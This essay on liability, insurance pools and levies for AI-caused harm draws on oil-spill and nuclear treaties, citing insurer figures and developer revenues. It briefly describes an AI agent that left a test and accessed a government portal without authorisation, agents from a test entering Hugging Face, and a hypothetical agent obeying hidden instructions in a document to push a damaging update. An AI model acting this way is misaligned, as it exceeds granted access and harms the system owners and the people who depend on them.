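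A presumption of causation would help when logs are incomplete. Suppose records show that a developer's agent entered a hospital's network an hour before patient files disappeared. Under the presumption, the developer would have to show that something else deleted the files, whereas the hospital would otherwise have to rule out every other intruder. The hospital should first have to prove that the agent had been in its network. Otherwise, a developer might have to pay for ordinary ransomware attacks that its agent had no part in.

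### The Australian portal case

In the portal case, OpenAI trained the model, deployed the agent and gave it the task, so a rule placing liability on any of those roles would lead to the same company. A lawyer told Information Age that criminal offences of unauthorised access are a poor fit for AI agents, because an agent cannot have intent and a prosecutor would have to prove the company's. Under strict liability, Services Australia would have to prove only the access and its losses, and OpenAI has already admitted the access.

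Trout's scheme would probably not apply, because the portal was separate from other systems and held mostly aggregate statistics. An AI treaty would have to list unauthorised access clearly to cover the case, because the agent damaged almost nothing. It only read files and wrote one small test file. A court that followed the *Merlin* case, in which radioactive dust did not count as damage to a house, might find that no damage had occurred.

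The table applies oil-style rules to the agency's likely losses.

| Loss | Would the scheme pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking OpenAI's report and searching for further access | Yes | Reasonable steps to limit the damage |
| Taking the portal offline or adding temporary protection | Yes | The same |
| Repairing the weakness that the agent used | Probably not, or only in part | The agency would have had to repair it anyway |
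| The national task force and the work on new legislation | No | Public policy, not a response to this damage |
| Value of the non-public statistics | No, unless the agency could prove a financial loss | The rules put no price on harm without a cost |

If 12 analysts spent ten working days on the response at 1,000 Australian dollars a day each, the admitted claim would be 120,000 dollars. These figures are invented, but they suggest the scale. A claim like this would need only a quick way to check timesheets, not a liability limit or a fund.

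OpenAI might try to reduce even that sum. It could argue that Services Australia failed to limit the damage, since OpenAI's email lay unread for about a day and a half and the agency took five days to confirm the weakness. That argument would probably fail, because OpenAI had itself waited about four weeks to send the email. OpenAI could also argue that the weakness in the portal was Services Australia's fault. The CLC lets a court reduce an award if the victim's negligence contributed to the damage, and the same rule in an AI treaty would bring a dispute about security standards into almost every claim. The nuclear treaties are more useful here because they allow a reduction only for the victim's gross negligence or intent.

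The government's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would also apply to the developer if it failed to take "reasonable steps" to stop its model from causing harm. But the offence would punish the developer without compensating the agency, and prosecutors would have to show what the reasonable steps were.

### A cyber loss in three countries

A larger accident would show how the candidates for liability differ. Suppose a small software firm in Singapore maintains its customers' computers with an agent built on an American developer's hosted model. A criminal who cannot be identified plants hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads. The agent then sends a damaging update to ports, factories and hospitals in Malaysia, Germany and Australia, and their systems are down for four days.

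| Loss | Million US dollars | Admitted under oil-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring systems and data | 500 | 500 |
| Injuries to hospital patients | 100 | 100 |
| Income lost by organisations whose systems failed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Income lost by their suppliers and customers | 900 | 300 |
| Loss of reputation | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,100 |

Claims in the fourth row would cause the most argument. The 1992 Fund judges how closely a loss is connected to the pollution partly by distance from the polluted coast, and distance means little in a computer network. Assessors could still ask how much a business depended on the failed systems and whether it had an alternative. A haulier that works only for one closed port would qualify, while a shop that received its stock a week late probably would not. In the table, a third of these losses are assumed to qualify.

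The criminal would owe victims the full amount but pay nothing, so their compensation would depend mainly on whom the treaty made liable. If the deployer, the Singapore firm, were liable and had 50 million dollars in insurance and assets, victims would recover about 2 per cent of the admitted losses. If the developer were liable, with a limit of 1 billion dollars, they would recover about 48 per cent. With a limit as high as Trout's, they could recover everything if there were enough insurance or assets.

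If the treaty copied the shipowner's defence, the developer would argue that the criminal wholly caused the damage. That argument would probably fail, because the agent contributed by obeying instructions hidden in a document, a known weakness of such systems. But the victims might wait years for a court to reject the defence.

The choice of trigger would matter almost as much. Suppose the admitted losses were 900 million dollars in Malaysia, 700 million in Germany and 500 million in Australia. A threshold of 1 billion dollars per country would exclude every victim, but the same threshold for the whole accident would include them all. The treaty should therefore add the losses together. It should probably also count losses in countries that have not joined, even if people there cannot claim, so that a victim's rights do not depend on how many other countries have ratified.

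Suppose the Singapore firm had downloaded an open model instead. The developer could not have seen the agent at work or stopped it. If the holder were liable, victims would again recover 2 per cent. If the developer were liable, it would have to insure against everything strangers might do with its model for as long as copies existed. Few insurers would sell that policy, and developers might respond by releasing models through companies with no assets, much as some shipowners put each tanker in its own company. For open models, neither party is a reliable source of compensation, so most of the money would have to come from a pool.

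## Financing payments for AI harm and bringing states in

In the oil system, the shipowner's insurer pays first, and most spills cost the Fund nothing. A pool for AI harm would also need insurers to pay first, but in 2026 they sell developers far less cover than a large accident would require.

### The policies on sale

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers who specialise in AI put those companies' potential liabilities at tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, though this estimate may be too high because they have policies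 to sell.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its share sale, saying that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But the filing also describes a shortfall that has already happened, in which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a 1.5 billion dollar copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

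From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy covering AI agents that exceed their authority, act without approval or expose data. The policy may also pay claims for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A similar policy with a high enough limit could help the victims of a firm like the Singapore software company in the earlier example.

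The wording of an AI insurance policy can matter as much as its coverage limit. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. An agent that leaves a test to attack another company is probably not being used for its declared purpose. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Such terms could exclude the kind of incident that put AI insurance in the news in 2026.

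Insurers are withdrawing cover for AI losses that they had covered unintentionally. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry is in policies that neither include nor exclude it, Hindustan Times reports. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid any that impose such exclusions, which may slow the spread of exclusions.

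A treaty could address narrow insurance terms, but not the shortage of money. Under the CLC, an insurer cannot refuse to pay spill victims because the shipowner gave false information or missed a premium. An AI treaty could likewise make the insurer pay victims even if the developer had used the model for an undeclared purpose, then let the insurer recover the money from the developer.

### What insurers have priced well and badly

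Insurers dislike insuring AI partly because they have almost no past losses on which to base prices. An appendix to the December 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares insurers' record on four other kinds of disaster.

| Risk | What insurers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Sold cover with low limits and many exclusions | The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about 3 billion dollars, but claims took only 32.4 per cent of cyber premiums that year |
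| Pandemics | Life insurers modelled them, but most insurers of business losses did not | Life insurers coped with Covid-19, while the others lost heavily |
| Reactor accidents | Charged premiums that implied serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, when a government study said once in 20,000 | Later accident data came closer to the insurers' figure |
| Terrorism | Included it in ordinary policies at no extra charge | The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them 32.5 billion dollars |

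The paper concludes that insurers do well with dangers they have foreseen, even when data are scarce, and badly with those they have not. The nuclear case is the most encouraging for AI, because insurers with very little accident data did better than government experts. But American nuclear insurers took on little of the risk, and after inflation the most they will pay is not much higher than in 1957. The cyber figure also makes insurers' record look better than it was, because Merck and some other victims of NotPetya claimed on property policies, which cyber statistics leave out.

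Insurers have now considered the risk of AI agents breaking into computers, but they may not have anticipated the next kind of AI accident. A compensation scheme that relied only on insurers would be weakest for accidents they had not foreseen.

### Compulsory cover for a few developers

Yoshua Bengio (2025), an AI researcher and Turing Prize winner, argued in November that liability insurance could be "an excellent market-based incentive" for AI developers to work safely. According to the Financial Times headline, he urged governments to force AI firms to buy "nuclear-style insurance", but in his own post he called it "an option worth considering". He was more interested in safety than compensation, and insurance does not automatically produce both, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them.

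*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers can outweigh that effect. Its method has two steps:

1. Find out what makes companies careless when they have no insurance. They may have too few assets to pay for the damage, be racing their competitors or underestimate the danger.
2. Check whether an insurer could correct the problem through inspections, conditions of cover, safety research or premiums that reflect the risk.

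For frontier AI, the paper finds the case strongest for catastrophes outside ordinary product use. Developers are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. The blog of LawAI, a research institute, illustrates the second problem with an example from fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for their protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire it prevents.

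The paper therefore recommends a narrow and deep mandate. A few frontier developers would have to buy at least about 2 billion dollars of cover for named catastrophic risks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, which insurers usually exclude. They could not use a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. A broad mandate of about 100 million dollars for both developers and deployers would do much less, because insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims arrived.

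No one sells 2 billion dollars of such cover today. From conversations with insurers, the paper estimates that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, and that the market would probably fail for limits much above 500 million. For comparison, it estimates that the most any company can buy for one risk, by combining several policies, is about 20 billion dollars. It suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as shipowners and nuclear utilities have done, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers refuse.

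The price would not be the obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was 16.96 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a rate of about 68 billion a year. At 10 per cent, cover of 2 billion would cost 200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of that revenue. A start-up with 100 million dollars of revenue would go bankrupt paying the same premium. The paper suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover, and drafters could copy the structure of the tanker formula. For example:

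```
Cover = 20 million dollars
        + 1% of yearly revenue above 100 million dollars
        up to a ceiling of 2 billion dollars
```

The start-up would need 20 million dollars of cover and would pay at most 2 million a year for it. Anthropic would need about 700 million, probably more than the market would sell it now. Revenue has the same main advantage as tonnage, since auditors already check it, and the same main weakness, since a developer's income is a poor guide to the damage it could do.

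A developer could be liable for more than the cover it must hold. For companies with large assets, drafters could leave liability unlimited, as Germany and Japan do for reactors.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the paper's author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from a large insurance mandate. The paper discloses the author's job and says that the company did not fund the work. Second, cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones, and AI developers would be harder to judge. The paper responds that an insurer can still refuse cover to a developer that lacks basic defences, such as protection against instructions hidden in documents, and that even crude premiums based on size would discourage rapid expansion.

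Under a fault rule, courts compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry, so the industry's sole insurer could save money by keeping safety practices lax. Under strict liability, it saves money only by preventing accidents or disputing their cause.

### What to charge a levy on

Oil companies pay the 1992 Fund for each tonne they receive. A fund for AI harm has no equally obvious unit to charge for, and each of the three main candidates would mean charging different people.

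If companies paid a levy on AI revenue, that revenue would be easy to audit when AI is a company's only business, as at Anthropic, but harder at Google or Meta, where AI is part of a search engine or an advertising system. A company that gives its model away would pay nothing on it. The levy would also miss internal testing, which earns nothing, although the agents that entered Hugging Face came from a test.

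A levy on computing power would cover testing and training as well as sales. The CSC similarly uses reactor power to help set each country's contribution after an accident. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 14.4 billion dollars, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly 19 billion. A 1 per cent levy on that spending would have raised about 190 million, against 330 million from the same levy on revenue. But developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the same chips also do unrelated work, so someone would have to decide how to divide the levy. Better chips and software also let a developer do more with the same amount of computing power.

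A levy on **use by deployers** would come closest to the oil levy. Oil importers pay in the country where the oil arrives, whoever produced it, and businesses would pay in the country where they use the model. A threshold could spare small users, as the oil levy exempts companies that receive 150,000 tonnes or less. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, so a threshold at that level would produce a manageable list of payers. The developer's invoices would show how much each had used.

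A use levy would miss companies that run open models on their own computers, because they receive no invoice. When a business gets a model through a software supplier, both might pay the levy, just as the levy on oil is charged again if the oil lands twice. Careful deployers would also subsidise careless ones, a defect of all the existing levies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises the American oil spill fund, which depends on a tax per barrel, for doing nothing to discourage carelessness, and accepts such funds only alongside strict regulation.

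A levy on use therefore suits a fund meant to pay victims, particularly if the developers' home countries do not join. If those countries joined, a levy on computing power would put more of the cost on the companies that create the risk.

### A one per cent levy

Anthropic's figures come from its own filing. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue is known only from press reports. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near 70 billion dollars. That figure, like the Anthropic figure here, projects recent sales over a year.

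```
Anthropic: 16.96 billion x 4     =  67.8 billion dollars (company filing)
OpenAI                           =  70   billion dollars (press report)
Total                            = 137.8 billion dollars
Levy of 1%                       =   1.38 billion dollars a year
```

Two companies could thus raise more in a year than the 750 million SDR (about 1.08 billion dollars) that the oil treaties make available for the largest spill. The rate would be far higher than that of the oil levy, which costs importers about a third of a penny a barrel, well under 0.01 per cent of the oil's value. A 1 per cent levy would have cost Anthropic about 170 million dollars in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of 567 million. Its growth also slowed that quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

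The year on which a levy is based would greatly affect how much it raises. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about 35 billion dollars, judging by its figures for staff and revenue per employee. A levy on that revenue would raise about half as much from the company as one on its current revenue rate. In an industry that grows this fast, copying the 1992 Fund's use of past receipts would make an AI fund's levies lag the risk by a year.

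Drafters would also have to choose between collecting contributions every year and collecting them only after an accident, as the oil funds mostly do. The table shows how much of one year's revenue the two companies would need to cover losses of different sizes.

| Loss | Billion dollars | Share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one oil spill | 1.08 | 0.8% |
| Admitted losses in the three-country cyber example | 2.1 | 1.5% |
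| Most that one company can insure | 20 | 15% |
| Fukushima compensation so far | 71 | 52% |
| Limit above which Trout expects little extra care | 200 | 145% |

If the companies paid in seven yearly instalments, as American reactor owners would, a loss of 20 billion would cost them about 2 per cent of revenue a year, which is heavy but conceivable. A loss as large as Fukushima's would take more than 7 per cent a year for seven years, and victims would need a lender in the meantime.

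### Few payers and shared faults

The American reactor pool has about 95 reactors, so each reactor's share of a claim is about 1 per cent. If five AI developers split a claim equally, each would pay a fifth. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the other four would each pay a quarter, perhaps just as customers were abandoning AI products because of the accident. The first oil fund got into difficulty when its largest contributors left, and an AI fund could do so after losing one company.

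Copies of a model also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for 1 million dollars each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim every year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. It could charge each customer 15,000 dollars a year, collect 150 million and usually make a profit. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model and a single fault makes every copy fail at once. The average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and 10 billion dollars in a bad one, which is 67 years of premiums.

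Real faults would seldom affect every customer, because businesses give their agents different tools and different tasks. Insurers could also limit their losses as the nuclear pools do, by capping what they pay for one accident, but victims would then bear any losses above the cap.

A fund that depended on the same few developers would not spread this risk. It would work better if deployers in many industries and companies that sell computing power also contributed, because they would not all lose their income if one model lost its reputation.

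### The state behind the fund

Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have called for the American government to back AI liabilities. The argument is that some losses are larger than any company or insurer could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also points out that a bankrupt company loses nothing more from further harm. Governments would probably have to help the victims of a very large accident anyway, as Japan's did, and a scheme agreed beforehand could make developers contribute to the cost.

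Trout proposes government reinsurance for risks that nobody else will insure. In the later paper, the state would charge developers a risk-based premium and could spend the money on safety. The premium would be hard to set. For a possible 100-billion-dollar loss, the fair premium is 100 million dollars a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but 1 billion if it is 1 in 100. Trout mentions prediction markets as a possible way to choose between such figures, but acknowledges that they need much more work.

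The objection to a government backstop is that taxpayers would pay for a disaster while shareholders keep the profits. In a short essay, aashishreddy argues for a sovereign backstop but concedes that the American nuclear law "socialised liability beyond industry capacity". Tran also doubts that governments should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Charging developers a low premium would make the problem worse, because they could take more risk at public expense.

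Noema prefers punitive damages, which are awards above the victim's actual loss. After a smaller accident, courts could use them to make a developer pay for the larger one it had risked. This would avoid the subsidy and punish carelessness early. But it would not compensate the victims of the larger accident, and courts in other countries would be unlikely to enforce the award.

Japan's approach after Fukushima is a better model than an outright guarantee. The state advanced the money, and the electricity companies are repaying it. If the two AI companies repaid a 71-billion-dollar advance with 2 per cent of their present revenue each year, repayment would take about 26 years. Taxpayers would still lose money if the companies failed before repaying it all or if the state charged no interest.

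A national backstop would also do little for people abroad unless a treaty gave them a claim on it. The American terrorism insurance programme, under which the Treasury shares insurers' largest losses, mostly covers attacks inside the United States. Congress would probably limit an AI programme the same way.

### Which states would have to join

The companies that train the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. The United States has not joined the oil funds, and China has joined only for Hong Kong. Tran sees rivalry between governments as the main obstacle to a worldwide scheme, since each may fear that the cost would slow its own developers and help its rival's.

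A fund can start paying before the AI developer's country joins. The 1992 Fund compensated people in Trinidad and Tobago for oil spilled from the barge *Gulfstream*, although nobody knew who owned it. An AI fund could likewise pay a hospital in a member state, whichever country the model came from, and collect its levy from businesses that use AI in member states. Member states would bear the cost of mistakes made in other countries until the fund recovered money from the developer.

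The fund's main difficulty would be recovering money from developers. If 30 states set up a fund without the United States, it could win a judgment against an American developer in a member state's court, but enforcing that judgment in the United States would be as uncertain as it would be for a Canadian family. The fund could collect from the developer's assets inside the member states, such as offices, data centres and money that customers owe.

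In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. If governments used the channel to report harm done to each other's citizens, victims might learn sooner that they had a claim.

### Routes that need fewer states

Developers could act first by signing a contract among themselves, as tanker owners did when they agreed to reimburse the oil funds. A proposal published by Lawfare would go further and make frontier firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage above what one of them could pay. It is modeled on American guaranty associations, through which a state's insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. Joint liability is meant to give firms a reason to monitor one another, as reactor owners do. But AI developers compete more closely than most electricity companies and would not want rivals inspecting unreleased models.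 The proposal would also need a law to make it binding. A voluntary contract would be quicker, but the riskiest firms might not sign it. It would also have to let victims claim directly, or a firm could resist their claims as the London P&I Club resisted Spain's.

Insurance could also give some force to the voluntary safety agreement between AI companies and the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem reported under the agreement, according to Hindustan Times. That could make executives more careful, but it would not compensate the people their company had harmed. It might also discourage staff from reporting problems.

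A stronger route is to make market access depend on insurance, as the rules for tankers do. In 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their insurance, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Governments could similarly require any developer that sells AI services in their territory to hold a certificate of cover from an insurer that local victims can sue directly.

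The certificate should cover all harm that the developer's systems do in the country, including harm from tests run elsewhere. OpenAI has customers in Australia, so this rule would have given Services Australia an insurer to claim against for the Medicare breach, even though the agent was not part of any product sold there.

Developers might leave a small country rather than comply with its requirements. A group the size of the European Union would have much more power over them, and smaller states could recognise its certificates, as CLC members recognise one another's. The required cover would have to start low, since insurers offer at most a few hundred million dollars. If $500 million of cover were available at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent, Anthropic would pay $30 million to $50 million a year, less than a thousandth of its current annualised revenue.

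This route has some of the tanker system's weaknesses. People can download an open model from anywhere without passing through a checkpoint like a port, and unlicensed resellers could evade the requirement as the shadow fleet evades tanker rules. The United States might also treat the requirement as a trade barrier, as it has treated other countries' taxes on its technology companies. A rule that applied equally to domestic and foreign developers would be easier to defend.

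The last route is a treaty among a few states, including the United States if possible. The United States helped shape the CSC because American nuclear suppliers feared lawsuits in foreign courts, and AI developers now have the same worry. An Ontario court has accepted a case against OpenAI, and courts in other countries may do the same. A treaty could offer developers a known limit on their liability and protection from repeated lawsuits over the same accident. In return, victims would get strict liability, guaranteed insurance and judgments that American courts would have to enforce.

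The choice of court would be the hardest part of that bargain. Under the nuclear rule, an Australian agency might have to sue in California because the AI agent ran there, whereas the oil rule would let it sue at home. A compromise would be to use the courts of the victim's country for claims that the insurance can cover, and a single court to divide the money when the insurance falls short.

Even a treaty with few members could be delayed for a long time if it needed the United States to join. The 1984 protocols to the oil-pollution conventions never entered into force because the United States did not ratify them. An AI treaty should therefore set conditions for entry into force that its first few members can meet by themselves, and base its levy on something they can count without American help.
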